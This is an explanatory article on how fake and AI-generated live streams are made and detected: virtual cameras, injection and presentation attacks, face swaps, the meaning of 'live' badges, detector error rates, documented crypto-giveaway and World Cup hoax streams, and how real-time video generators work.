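# Fake webcams and live streams: how AI-generated and staged feeds are made and detected

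## How live video reaches a viewer and where it can be faked

A live feed is video that someone presents to viewers as being filmed while they watch. It may come from a fixed webcam above a harbour, a broadcaster's camera or the laptop of someone on a call. The feed is fake if it is not what it is presented as. The video may be an old recording. A generative model (AI software that produces pictures) may have made the whole scene, or only the speaker's face. Or the video may be genuine but have the wrong title.

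Most of these tricks are older than generative AI. Simonchik's *Video injection attacks* illustrates one with the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which thieves send a casino's guards a recording of an undisturbed vault while they rob the real one. AI has added pictures of scenes that never existed and software that replaces a person's face while they are talking.

Much of the precise vocabulary for faked live video comes from remote identity checks, in which a bank or public office films an applicant's face over the internet and compares it with the photograph on a document. That field has standards, test laboratories and published error rates, and its terms apply fairly well to public streams.

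### From the scene to the screen

A harbour webcam's lens focuses an image onto a sensor, which turns the light into numbers many times a second. A driver, the software that connects a device to the operating system, passes these frames to a streaming or calling program. The program compresses them and sends them over the internet to a platform's server. The server compresses them again and sends copies to viewers, whose browsers show the video on a page with a title, perhaps a location, and a "live" badge. Each stage receives only data from the stage before it, so the company that runs the server has no direct evidence that the video came from a camera pointed at a harbour.

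A live feed can first be faked at the scene itself. In a staged feed, the video is real, but someone has arranged or described the scene to deceive viewers. An actor can play a part, a shop can dress up a warehouse as a workshop, or a webcam's owner can point it at one town and say it shows another. Everything after the lens works normally, so inspecting the camera, driver or compressed video will reveal nothing wrong.

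A faker can also put a false object in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask, or a screen playing a recording. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, call this a presentation attack because the forgery passes through a genuine camera. Carta (2025), writing from the attacker's side in *Injection attack*, notes that filming a screen lowers image quality. Good identity-check software also now recognises a filmed screen easily, so attackers have good reason to bypass the camera.

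Fakers usually bypass the physical camera with a virtual camera, which is software that presents any video source to other programs as if it were a physical camera. A video-calling program gets a list of cameras from the operating system and takes frames from whichever one the user picks, without examining the hardware. A virtual camera is one more entry on that list. Microsoft and Apple both openly support virtual cameras. Microsoft documents a Windows function that creates them and, by default, registers them in a general category for video cameras. Apple's *Create camera extensions with Core Media IO*, a 2022 session for developers, promotes software cameras that work with any app that takes a camera input, and mentions special effects in video meetings as one use. Because virtual cameras have such ordinary uses, finding one on somebody's laptop is weak evidence of fraud.

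Web pages access cameras through a standard from W3C, the consortium that writes web standards. *Media Capture and Streams* (2025) defines the source of a video track as anything from a physical webcam to a video file, a network resource or a still image, although the document covers only cameras and microphones. A new track begins in a state named "live", regardless of when the video was filmed.

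Windows adds the words "Windows Virtual Camera" to the name of every camera that this function creates, so that users can tell them from physical ones. But an attacker can use other software and can often change the camera's name. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, collected 2,812 attack sessions in browsers and could identify the virtual camera program by its label in only about a quarter of them.

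An injection attack feeds false video into a system in place of the camera's signal. According to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's rules for identity checks, the attack occurs between the point of capture and the server or human agent's workstation where the comparison is made. Besides virtual cameras, Simonchik lists USB sticks that have no optics but register as ordinary cameras, scripts that swap the video inside a browser, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, and interception of the video as it crosses a network.

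Carta, who edited the European specification for testing defences against injection, distinguishes between the method of an attack, which is how the false video gets in, and the instrument, which is the false video itself. The instrument may be a stolen recording, with or without alterations, or a wholly artificial face. An attacker chooses the method and instrument separately. The same virtual camera can carry either an old clip or a face swap, in which software replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the first person's movements. Defences against the method look for signs of a false camera, while defences against the instrument look for signs in the picture, so success at one task doesn't show that a defence will succeed at the other.

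Face swapping shows why it matters where along the path a feed is faked. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe two cases. In the simpler one, an impostor plays prepared images or video through a virtual camera, without using a physical camera. In the other, a physical camera films the impostor live, and software changes the face before the video reaches the calling program. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* explains that in an injection attack, a real face in front of the camera does not prove that the feed is genuine, because someone has replaced the signal further along.

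Faking a public broadcast is easier than attacking a bank, because nobody requires broadcasters to use a camera. Facebook does not supply the streaming software for its live videos. Outside programs or dedicated hardware send a compressed stream to an address, along with a key that links the stream to a particular live post but contains no information about a camera. These programs are designed to combine sources and can use a recorded file as easily as a camera.

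Encryption does little to prevent fake live streams. Facebook's *Best Practices* recommends an encrypted connection for streams, which stops an outsider on the network from replacing an honest sender's video in transit. But the sender of a fake stream is usually the one faking it, so the video is already false before it is encrypted.

The platform routinely re-encodes the video, or compresses it again, which removes some of the fine detail a detector might have used. Das and colleagues also mark later points where an intruder could tamper with a system's score, logs or answer. These are ordinary computer break-ins, and they can happen even when the video is genuine.

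The last place a live video can be faked is the page around the picture. The broadcaster writes the title and enters the location shown on Facebook's live map. Facebook also lets broadcasters make a live video embeddable on other sites, so it can appear under a caption written by someone who had no part in filming it. Mislabelling needs no technical skill and works even with a genuine live camera.

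### What the "live" badge shows

A platform's "live" badge means only that someone is transmitting video now, and the platforms' own documents support no more than that. Viewers tend to assume that the video is also being filmed now.

YouTube's *Learn about live streams* describes live streams as media "broadcasted in real-time", where "real-time" refers to the broadcasting rather than the filming. Google, which owns YouTube, tells developers that the broadcaster's own software confirms that the incoming stream is active, then sends the request that moves the broadcast from one status to the next. In Google's *Life of a Broadcast*, the process ends when the sender stops transmitting and sets the status to "complete". A broadcaster can complete these steps with a prerecorded file as well as with a live camera.

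Facebook tells developers that they can stream a previously recorded video as a live one, but asks them to stream only live content. Elsewhere in its guidance, Facebook accepts that a live broadcast may sometimes cut to an old clip, as television news does. According to the same guidance, a video can still show as live well after it has ended if the closing steps on the platform fail to start.

Some commercial services legitimately broadcast recordings as live streams. Livepush, for example, offers to stream a customer's uploaded video with the live badge, viewer count and live chat, and suggests using it for webinars, product launches and round-the-clock channels. Many of these streams are harmless, and a channel that plays music over a looping animation deceives hardly anybody. But a live badge, a rising viewer count and a busy chat don't prove that a video is being filmed as people watch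 it.

Some platforms also have rules about what a live stream can contain. TikTok Shop, the video app's sales arm, bans AI-generated voices and audio recordings from its shopping streams. Switcher Studio's *TikTok bans AI voices from shopping livestreams* lists lost commission, removal and account bans as penalties. PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's quality rules ban AI voices and still images from lives* reports that streams must also show moving pictures from a real-world setting. These rules let the platform punish sellers who break them, but to catch those sellers it still needs a way to tell a recording from a live camera.

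Even genuine live video reaches viewers slightly late. Facebook puts the delay between going live and appearing on the page at about four to five seconds. A stream can therefore count as live despite a lag of that order, and any test that compares it with a clock or with outside events has to allow for the delay.

### Three questions and five fakes

People often ask of a suspicious stream whether it is "real", which runs three separate questions together:

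1. Is the picture synthetic, meaning that a generative model produced all or part of it?
2. Is a camera filming it now?
3. Does it show the place, person or event that the sender claims?

For a genuine live feed of a harbour, the answers are no, yes and yes. The table compares five common fakes with those answers. A fake "fails" a question if the correct answer would expose it, and "passes" otherwise.

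| Fake | Synthetic? | Filmed now? | What the sender claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped recording of the right place | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Video-game footage offered as a real event | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Pre-made AI clip offered as a real event | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Live face swap | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Acted scene, sent as the actors perform it | Passes | Passes | Fails |

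No column catches all five. The looped recording is a problem for anyone who relies on AI detection. *Towards Secure Authentication*, by Husseini and Dugelay, distinguishes two kinds of injected video, deepfakes (AI-altered faces) and replays of authentic footage, and notes that replays contain no traces of manipulation. Software that looks for those traces can correctly report that a replayed feed is not synthetic, even though the viewer is watching old footage. The loop also passes the third question, because it shows the place named in the stream's title and only the time is wrong.

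Video game footage is not synthetic in the narrow sense, even though no camera filmed it, because a game engine draws its pictures from rules and models that programmers wrote, without a generative model. There is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on the traces of AI generators to flag it. Somebody may well be playing the game during the stream, in which case the footage is new rather than prerecorded.

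Evidence that a camera is running does little to expose a live face swap, because the swap uses a real camera. An acted scene is even harder to expose, because a real camera films it at the right time and only the sender's claims about it are false. Exposing it requires knowledge from outside the video, such as who the people are, where the street is, and what happened there that day.

Failing the first question also doesn't prove deceit. A person on a video call in front of an AI-made background is sending partly synthetic video, and so is a performer with an openly artificial face. Whether either is a fake depends on what the viewer has been led to believe.

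### Counting a detector's mistakes

A percentage quoted for the performance of detection software can mean several things. Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 100 fake streams and 100 real ones. The detector gives each stream a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. If it flags 90 of the fakes and 5 of the real streams, its detection rate, the share of fakes it flags, is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of real streams it flags, is 5%.

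Lowering the detection threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more real streams, and raising it does the opposite. For example, a lower threshold might catch 97 fakes and wrongly flag 20 real streams. A detection rate is therefore close to meaningless without the false-positive rate, because a program that flags every stream would detect every fake.

The share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real streams it wrongly flags don't depend on how common fakes are, but the share of its flags that are correct does. If one stream in a thousand on a platform is fake, 100,000 streams include 100 fakes. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real streams would flag 90 fakes and 4,995 real streams, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

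Researchers often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real stream. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs, and if the fake scores higher in 9,600 of them, the AUC is 0.96. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every fake scores higher than every real stream.

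Husseini and Dugelay trained a classifier to tell compressed video frames from uncompressed ones. They reasoned that injected video has usually been compressed, while an identity-check service could take raw frames from a genuine camera. The classifier's AUC was 0.498 on the most lightly compressed video they tested, which is no better than guessing. It rose to 0.948 at a moderate compression setting and 0.995 at the heaviest.

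A high AUC does not show how well a detector will perform at the threshold used in practice. In the count above, the 90 flagged fakes must all score higher than the 95 unflagged real streams, so 8,550 of the 10,000 pairs are ranked correctly. The 10 missed fakes must all score lower than the 5 wrongly flagged real streams, so 50 pairs are ranked incorrectly. The other 1,400 pairs could be ranked correctly or incorrectly. The same result of 90 fakes caught and 5 false alarms is therefore consistent with any AUC from 0.855 to 0.995.

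Identity checks use two error rates of their own. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. If the 200 streams had been applicants at a bank, the APCER would be 10%, which is 100% minus the detection rate, and the BPCER would be 5%, the same as the false-positive rate. Some papers average the two, which gives 7.5% here, but readers can't tell from the average whether the system accepts too many attacks or rejects too many genuine users.

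Reported error rates vary widely. Das and colleagues tested publicly available AI models on artificial identity cards of a kind that was new to the models. Even the strongest model accepted more than one forged card in four (an APCER above 25%) at settings that favoured security. For remote face checks, Temoshok and colleagues use a related measure, the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts, and require it to be below 7%.

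Vendors can set a target for BPCER, the share of genuine users wrongly rejected, but the actual rate depends on lighting and equipment. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. They counted a system's failure to answer as a rejection and judged each system on the phone with its highest rejection rate. In office light, seven of the nine stayed under a 3% benchmark. In near darkness, only one did, and a system that had rejected no genuine users in office light rejected 66% of them on one of the phones.

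## Fake live streams that were exposed and what they earned

People usually discover that a live stream is fake because its maker slips up. For example, a thumb comes into view, or the real event turns out to be running on another channel. Most makers in the known cases seem to have wanted money or an audience. Where they asked for cryptocurrency, researchers could add up what they took because those payments are recorded on public ledgers.

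### "Ukraine" streams that asked for gifts

Live streams that claimed to show the war in Ukraine appeared on TikTok within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. In *The rise of hoax news*, Dodds says these streams commonly showed nondescript streets in European cities, sometimes on a loop, with the noise of war dubbed over the top. TikTok lets viewers send a live host "gifts" worth real money, so hosts could make money from viewers who sympathized with the person they thought was filming.

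Abbie Richards, who wrote a report on false war footage for the campaign group Media Matters for America, was watching a supposed Ukrainian stream when a thumb appeared in the corner of the picture and scrolled through some videos. The host had accidentally revealed that they were filming another phone. This presentation attack was crude, but it still collected numerous donations.

*As Russia invades Ukraine, misinformers exploit TikTok’s audio features* (McCarthy, 2022) describes a stream with over 66,000 views that showed a boot twitching in front of a blown-out wall while a siren blared. The twitching appeared to repeat, which suggests that the footage was not live. McCarthy could not tell where the footage came from, so it may still have shown a real war.

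Other hosts streamed the view from a window, a balcony or a roof and played a siren on a loop. Ciaran O'Connor, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism, told McCarthy that the buildings could have been in Ukraine or in the middle of an Irish city. These streams are harder to expose than the boot because the camera may well have been live, and the siren and caption were the false parts.

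Sound was also the best clue. TikTok users can easily copy the audio from one video onto another, and McCarthy found nearly 600 videos that shared one burst of gunfire, many with text claiming to show Ukraine "live". One of the most watched, with more than 2.7 million views, showed a US Navy display plane taking off, in footage uploaded to YouTube in 2017. Richards used a web search to trace the sound of another supposed Ukrainian explosion to the 2020 blast in Beirut. That video got more than 5 million views in 12 hours, according to Dodds, even though the people in it were shouting in English. Some makers used video-game footage.

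Those were recorded clips described as "live", and they reached far more people than the streams McCarthy and Dodds describe. Unlike the clips, the streams had a gift button, but how much they collected is unknown because TikTok gifts leave no public record. Richards thought some hosts wanted money and others may just have wanted followers.

### False Musk, false Huang

In a giveaway scam, a celebrity appears to promise that anyone who sends cryptocurrency to a certain address will get back double. Victims get nothing back, and nobody can reverse the payment. Scammers had been running these for years with ordinary recordings of interviews, but AI lets them change what the celebrity says.

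On 18 June 2024, YouTube's algorithm recommended one such stream to a researcher at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online deception. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* describes footage of a Tesla stage event, altered so that Musk seemed to read the scammers' script. A QR code on screen led to a website that listed the payment addresses.

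The video was poor. It repeated every 200 seconds, and the fake Musk spoke with an odd cadence and read out what were evidently script headings, such as "Detailed Instructions Segment". The scammers put more effort into the channel, which normally carried gaming videos, had 420,000 subscribers and had YouTube's verification tick. They renamed it "Tesla", added the company's logo and hid the old videos, but overlooked one tab that still showed posts about games. They also let only an account named "Elon Musk" post in the chat, so nobody could use it to warn other viewers.

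DFRLab thought it more likely that scammers had borrowed or seized the channel than that its owner ran the scheme, but it could not rule out that the owner took a share of the money. Three days later, a moderator for another verified channel, with more than 631,000 subscribers, announced that hackers had used that channel for a scam stream. It ended up with the same false Tesla handle.

The scammers' wallets took in $50,537 in Bitcoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin. That total is more reliable than any hourly rate based on it. DFRLab says the money came in over two hours, but it also reports that the stream ran for more than seven hours, restarting every two, and that some of the payments came before its researchers began watching.

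On 28 October 2025, while the chip company Nvidia streamed a keynote by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a channel called "NVIDIA Live" streamed a deepfake of him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam* (2025), the fake at one point showed about 95,000 viewers, while the real speech showed 12,000. The fake was also the top result in YouTube searches for the event's name. The deepfake said the main talk would be briefly delayed for a "crypto mass adoption event", and the stream showed a QR code.

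The sales pitch was the obvious clue, and viewers could confirm their suspicion by opening Nvidia's own stream. That check works only when the event has a real broadcast, so it would not have helped against a fake Musk stream on a day when Musk wasn't giving a speech.

### Ceremonies, highlights and rabbits

A scheduled event suits a faker because people are already searching for a live stream and may accept the first plausible one. The 2026 football World Cup opened in Mexico City on 11 June. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake FIFA World Cup Opening Ceremony Deceives Over 1.4 Million Viewers* (2026) describes a YouTube channel that repeatedly streamed an AI-made opening ceremony, with elephants on the field, and drew over 1.4 million views before the stream came down. The entry is from a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Its title counts every view as a person deceived,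 which can't be right because some people presumably kept watching after they realised the ceremony was fake.

The fact-checking organisation Dubawa investigated a video of Ghana's supposed entrance at one of several such ceremonies. One TikTok user's post of the video had 238,400 views, and another's had more than 1.2 million. The excerpt came from about ten minutes into a two-hour YouTube video, which had received over 12,000 likes while it was live. YouTube had labelled the full video as AI-made, but the TikTok users presented the excerpt as real.

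Dubawa ran the video through two detection services, which put the chance that it was AI-generated at 66% and 59.2%. Some commenters had better evidence, including one who had been watching the sports channel SuperSport since three o'clock and had seen no such entrance.

The word "live" in a title also doesn't reliably show that a video was streamed. Dubawa found a video called "LIVE: FIFA World Cup 2026 Opening Ceremony" that was three minutes and 39 seconds long and had over 2.2 million views. Another channel streamed an AI-generated ceremony for more than 11 hours and got about 31,000 views. Both videos carried a disclosure that they were made by AI.

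Old footage can also deceive viewers without any AI. Mantzarlis (2025), in *YouTube ran highlights for Club World Cup games before they were played*, found "highlights" of a match between Juventus and Manchester City that more than 700,000 people had watched by the morning of the game. The City coach was dressed for cold weather, which was strange for Orlando in June. Nobody can post genuine highlights until a match ends, so fake ones have no genuine competition in search results before then. Mantzarlis reports that the scheme got millions of views and carried adverts from major brands, which suggests that the motive was money.

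Most of the political fakes documented on YouTube so far have been uploaded videos. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that mixed real news with invented events, such as strikes on military sites in Rzeszów, Poland. The network presented both in the same style, which made the invented events harder to spot.

Another network paid real actors $26 a video to deliver AI-written attacks on Democratic politicians in the United States and reached 45 million views, according to The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. YouTube closed 20 channels after two newsrooms, Semafor and Riddance AI, exposed them. The actors' faces were real, so software that looks for synthetic faces had no fakes to detect. An actor could do the same on a live stream for little more money.

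The most-viewed single clip showed rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night, supposedly filmed by a home security camera. A TikTok user posted it in July 2025, and it passed 200 million views. One rabbit vanished in mid-bounce, a clue that the clip was AI-generated. Like most AI-made security footage, it was a short recording, not a live stream.

Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* argues that crude AI videos, including animal videos and fake security-camera clips, are more worrying than AI's attempts at Hollywood scenes. There are good reasons to agree. A cheap camera at night records little colour or detail, so fur, hands and lettering, which video models often get wrong, are too blurred to inspect. The camera stays still, so the model doesn't have to keep the background consistent as the viewpoint moves. The clips last only seconds and often have no speech, so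 the model doesn't have to match lips to a voice. Viewers also accept smears and jumps in security footage because real footage has them too.

A stream that runs for hours loses much of this protection. The graininess remains, but the faker has to fill the time, either by repeating a recording, as the makers of the boot video apparently did, or by continuously generating new pictures. Either way, viewers have longer to notice a mistake.

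### Borrowed faces

Impersonating someone to a single victim can earn far more than a public stream. In early 2024 Hong Kong police disclosed that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the message that led to the call, but was reassured by seeing familiar faces. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office.

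Police believed the fraudsters in this case had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add false voices. The false colleagues gave instructions and hardly interacted with the victim. If that is right, the meeting was closer to a replayed feed than to a live face swap, and an unexpected question might have exposed it. People often cite the case as proof that criminals can fake a whole meeting in real time, but the police account doesn't support that.

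Software for live face swaps is on sale to the public. 404 Media's *Streamer Realtime Deepfakes Himself into Mr. Beast*, published by May 2026, reports that the British internet personality Sam Pepper used an app called Delulu to take on the face of the YouTube star MrBeast on Kick, a streaming site with loose moderation. While posing as MrBeast, Pepper claimed to enjoy molesting boys. The app's makers market it to streamers.

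Pepper's regular viewers presumably knew whose stream they were watching, so few of them were probably deceived. But somebody could post a ten-second clip of a stunt like this without the context, as happened with Ghana's entrance at the World Cup. The motive also differed from that in the Hong Kong case. Pepper was known for provocative pranks, and this one depended on viewers recognising it as a prank.

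### What the scams took

Exposed cases are a biased sample of fake live streams. They are fakes whose makers slipped up, asked for money or copied an event that millions of people were watching elsewhere. Someone who loops an old recording of a quiet harbour and asks for nothing may never be found out, so the cases don't show what share of live streams is fake. They also don't show whether most fakes are as clumsy as the ones described here, since clumsy fakes are the easiest to catch. To get a better sample, researchers have to search for fakes systematically, and the two large attempts both concern giveaway scams.

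In *Double and Nothing*, Li, Yepuri and Nikiforakis began with the websites where the scammers send their victims. Every new secure website needs a certificate, and the companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. For the first six months of 2022, the researchers' software searched those logs for addresses containing words such as "bitcoin" or "musk", visited the sites and saved what it found. The researchers then checked the results by hand and identified 10,079 scam pages on 3,863 domains.

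Li and colleagues then added up every payment in Bitcoin, Ethereum, Cardano and Ripple to the wallet addresses on the pages. The total was $24.9 million at the period's lowest coin prices and $69.9 million at the highest. At least half of the Bitcoin, Cardano and Ripple wallets had received nothing. They concluded that a scam site needs plenty of visitors, which a hijacked channel with hundreds of thousands of subscribers provides.

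Li and colleagues found 595 senders who had made several Ripple payments to the same scammer. One sent about 1,000 coins and then about 1,000 more two hours later, perhaps thinking the first payment had not arrived.

These sums include any money that scammers moved between their own wallets, and they don't show how the victims reached the sites. Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) at least partly addressed both problems in *Give and Take* by recording the streams.

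For 26 weeks from July 2023, the researchers' software searched YouTube every half hour for live streams matching a list of cryptocurrency terms. Every seven and a half minutes, it recorded two seconds of each stream and collected the recent chat messages. Two seconds was enough because QR codes in a trial had typically stayed on screen for most of an hour. The software read the QR codes and links, visited the websites and copied the wallet addresses. The researchers then checked the results by hand and identified 2,069 scam streams on 1,632 channels. Most of these streams played a recorded video. In the trial, such streams also had fewer than ten chat messages each and no conversation between users, which is a useful warning sign for viewers.

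Liu and colleagues also planned to cover the streaming site Twitch, but dropped it after a two-week trial found no scams there. Their results for live video therefore come only from YouTube.

To connect payments with streams, the researchers counted a payment only if it arrived while a stream was advertising the address or within eight hours of the stream's end. They also discarded payments from known scammer wallets. These filters cut the count from 2,074 payments to 638, which came from 399 senders. The researchers used a similar method for scam tweets from the first half of 2022, using the domains that Li and colleagues had collected and allowing a week between tweet and payment.

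| | Scam tweets | YouTube streams |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 457,248 | 2,069 |
| Payments close in time | 671 | 638 |
| Different senders | 528 | 399 |
| Value of those payments | $2.69 million | $1.93 million |
| Value of all payments to the same addresses | $6.60 million | $4.71 million |
| Senders who paid | About 1 per 1,000 tweets | About 4 per 100,000 views |

Live streams account for well under half of the paper's headline figure of nearly $4.62 million, which is the sum of the two values in the fourth row. The last row can't be used to rank tweets against streams, because a tweet may have had thousands of readers or none.

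Each figure could be too high or too low. The eight-hour limit excludes a victim who watched a stream and paid the next day, but it may include a payment from someone who found the website another way. Cryptocurrency exchanges, where many people buy and hold coins, often send different customers' payments from one shared address, so the 399 senders may represent more than 399 people.

The two studies disagree about how much those exchanges could do to stop the fraud. Li and colleagues found that most Bitcoin and Cardano victims' wallets had made fewer than a hundred transactions. They assumed that individuals ran these wallets themselves, and concluded that warnings from exchanges would protect only a small minority of victims. Liu and colleagues traced 58% of the payments to exchanges, using labels from Chainalysis, a company that identifies exchange wallets partly by doing business with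 the exchanges. The labels are better evidence, because Li and colleagues guessed who ran a wallet from its number of transactions. If the 58% figure is right, exchanges could help many victims by warning them at the moment of payment, even if nobody has noticed that the video is fake.

### From viewers to victims

At four victims per 100,000 views, most streams caught few victims or none. The 2,069 streams had 399 senders, or about one for every five streams, and took an average of $934 each. But scammers can run the same recording on one channel after another at little cost, and a few victims lose a great deal. Twenty payments, averaging about $48,000 each, made up half of the money from YouTube. The smallest three-quarters or so of payments averaged less than $400.

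At this rate, a stream with 95,000 views would have 95,000 × 0.000039 = 3.7 victims. The average sender in the study paid about $4,800 in total, so the stream would earn around $18,000. This estimate is unreliable for any single stream, because earnings depend heavily on whether one of the rare large payers is watching.

The false Nvidia keynote did not have 95,000 views, however. It showed 95,000 concurrent viewers, which is the number watching at one moment, whereas views accumulate as people come and go. Tom's Hardware mixed the two up in its headline, which credits the hoax with five times more "views" than the real event. If the audience is steady, the two numbers are related roughly like this:

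views = concurrent viewers × length of stream ÷ average time each viewer stays

Estimating the likely losses from the peak audience requires knowing how long people stayed. If the audience had stayed at 95,000 for an hour, with each person watching for ten minutes, the stream would have had 95,000 × 60 ÷ 10 = 570,000 views, and the expected number of victims would be 22. If everyone had stayed for the full hour, the expected number would again be 3.7.

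Some of the viewers may also have been bots. Scammers can buy automated viewers, which make a stream look popular and may push it up the platform's recommendations. DFRLab suspected that this had happened with the fake Musk stream, which showed up to 81,000 concurrent viewers. Its researchers took a screenshot every minute, 223 in all, and used software to read the viewer count from each. The count rose and fell by as many as 20,000 at a time. Faking a live audience is harder than faking likes or followers because every fake viewer has to stay connected. DFRLab therefore took the suspected bots as a sign of a capable and well-funded operation.

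The stream's earnings also suggest that a large share of its 81,000 viewers were bots. At the averages that Liu and colleagues found, $50,537 corresponds to ten or eleven victims and about 270,000 views. Even an average audience of 40,000 over seven hours would fit that number of views only if each person had watched for about an hour, and hardly anyone would watch a 200-second loop for that long. This is a rough calculation for one stream, and the scammers may instead have earned unusually little that day. Some of the fake Huang stream's 95,000 viewers were probably bots too, although nobody seems to have published a minute-by-minute count for it.

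Bought viewers also lower the published rate of four victims per 100,000 views. If bots supplied half of the roughly 10 million views in the study, the scams caught about eight people per 100,000 human views.

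## What video generators can do in real time

Most of the scam streams in the last section played recordings. The person in a recording can't answer a question or turn their head on request, so a synthetic feed that responds to events needs a real-time generator, a model that produces video at least as fast as it plays. The generator can either redraw only the face in a real camera's picture, which is called a face swap, or draw the entire scene, which is called full generation.

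At 25 frames a second, either method has an average of 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 milliseconds for each frame. A program can generate a second's worth of frames together, as long as the batch takes no more than a second, but viewers then have to wait for the batch. Speed and delay are therefore separate measurements, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Swapping a face

Face-swapping software first finds the face in each frame and marks its area with a mask. A neural network reduces a photograph of the person being imitated to a set of numbers that describe identity, meaning whatever stays the same when that person smiles or turns. A generator combines these numbers with the pose, expression and lighting of the live frame to make a new face, which the program blends into the original picture. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of test fakes in several languages, describes one tool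 for live webcams that also sharpens the new face.

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, give the blending rule for their system, StreamingSwap. At each point of the picture, in compressed form,

result = w × new face + (1 − w) × original

where the weight w falls smoothly from 1 in the middle of the face to 0 outside it. The room behind the speaker is still the real room, so a check on the background would find nothing wrong. The clues are in the face and around its edge, where the two pictures mix. If the imitated person has wider cheeks than the speaker, for example, the mismatch can show at the border, as Chesakov, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) note in *A new face swap method for image and video domains*. According to *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022), odd colours and patterns along this border can expose a fake even when the detector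 has never seen the generator that made it.

Steep angles cause trouble because developers have generally trained these models on faces seen from the front. A frontal photograph also shows little of the side of the head. In profile, the nose and chin form the outline of the face against the background, so a new face with a different shape changes that outline, and the program has to fill in any background this exposes.

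A hand in front of the face creates a different problem, because part of the area the mask marks as face is now fingers. A simple swap may draw the new face over them or smear the two together. Hair and glasses can cause the same errors. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey, lists hands touching the face among the hard cases, along with teeth, tongues and shadows. The survey also mentions live fakes at 30 frames a second, so real-time speed was already possible by then and realism was the harder part.

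These weaknesses are shrinking. *FaceShifter* (2019) showed convincing swaps on still photographs with turned heads and partly covered faces. Newer systems let the generator see the whole original frame, including any hand or hair in front of the face, and Luo and colleagues say this preserves such details more faithfully. Some tests ask callers to turn their head or pass a hand in front of their face. A smeared finger is good evidence of a swap, but the absence of smearing is only weak evidence that the face is real.

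Another trace is flicker. Many fast programs generate each frame separately, and small differences between frames make the face jitter. Generating several frames together makes the motion smoother but adds delay. Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of program on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. InSwapper, which works frame by frame, ran at 28.6 frames a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds. StreamingSwap, which generates several frames together, ran at 21.2 frames a second with a delay of 1.78 seconds. It followed the speaker's lighting and head position more closely, but its faces resembled the imitated person less, scoring 0.58 for similarity in face-recognition software against InSwapper's 0.74. StreamingSwap stayed stable on videos of up to ten minutes.

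A 1.78-second delay would be awkward on a call, though people may blame the connection. Viewers wouldn't notice it on a public stream, which already reaches them a few seconds late.

### Generating the whole picture

Most video generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and repeatedly run a large neural network that removes some of it each time, until a video is left. Ordinary versions process the whole clip together. A mechanism called attention lets every frame draw on every other frame, including later ones, which helps keep a moving hand consistent from start to finish.

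This is also why they can't stream. The first frame isn't finished until the last one is, and the speech that drives the lips usually has to be available in advance. The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the clip's length, so a clip twice as long needs four times as much. In *Omni-LiveAvatar*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured one such model, LTX-2, at 0.60 frames a second on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That is 1.67 seconds per frame, about 42 times the limit for real-time video.

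To make a streaming version of a video generator, researchers first make the model causal, meaning that it generates each short block of video using only earlier blocks. It sends out each block and then starts on the next. Omni-LiveAvatar's blocks last one second.

They then cut the number of passes through the network by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns from a slow "teacher". *AlayaWorld* (2026) reports a reduction from about 30 passes per block to four. In the usual method, distribution matching, the student doesn't have to copy particular videos. Researchers add noise to one of its outputs, x, and push the output in the direction

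s_teacher(x) − s_student(x)

Each s, called a score, points towards changes that would make the noisy video more typical of that model's output. The difference between the scores pushes the student towards what the teacher tends to produce and away from what the student itself tends to produce. The difference is zero once both models produce the same range of videos. Distillation and the change to a causal model together made Omni-LiveAvatar about 33 times as fast as its teacher, LTX-2.

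A causal model also needs a record of what it has already shown. Keeping everything would make each block slower to generate than the last, so streaming systems keep a fixed amount. Omni-LiveAvatar keeps the first second of the video and the latest four seconds. If a mug leaves the picture for ten seconds in the middle of a long stream, the program has no record of it unless it appeared in the first second or the written description mentions it.

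### Why long runs drift

Researchers train models largely on clean video, but a streaming model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. If a block comes out slightly too dark, the next one starts from a dark picture and may darken it further. If each one-second block lost 0.1% of its brightness, the picture would keep 94% of its original brightness after a minute, and hardly anyone would notice, but it would keep less than 3% after an hour. Real errors are less regular, and some level off, but this accumulation is the basic reason a good ten-second clip is poor evidence of how a stream will look after ten hours.

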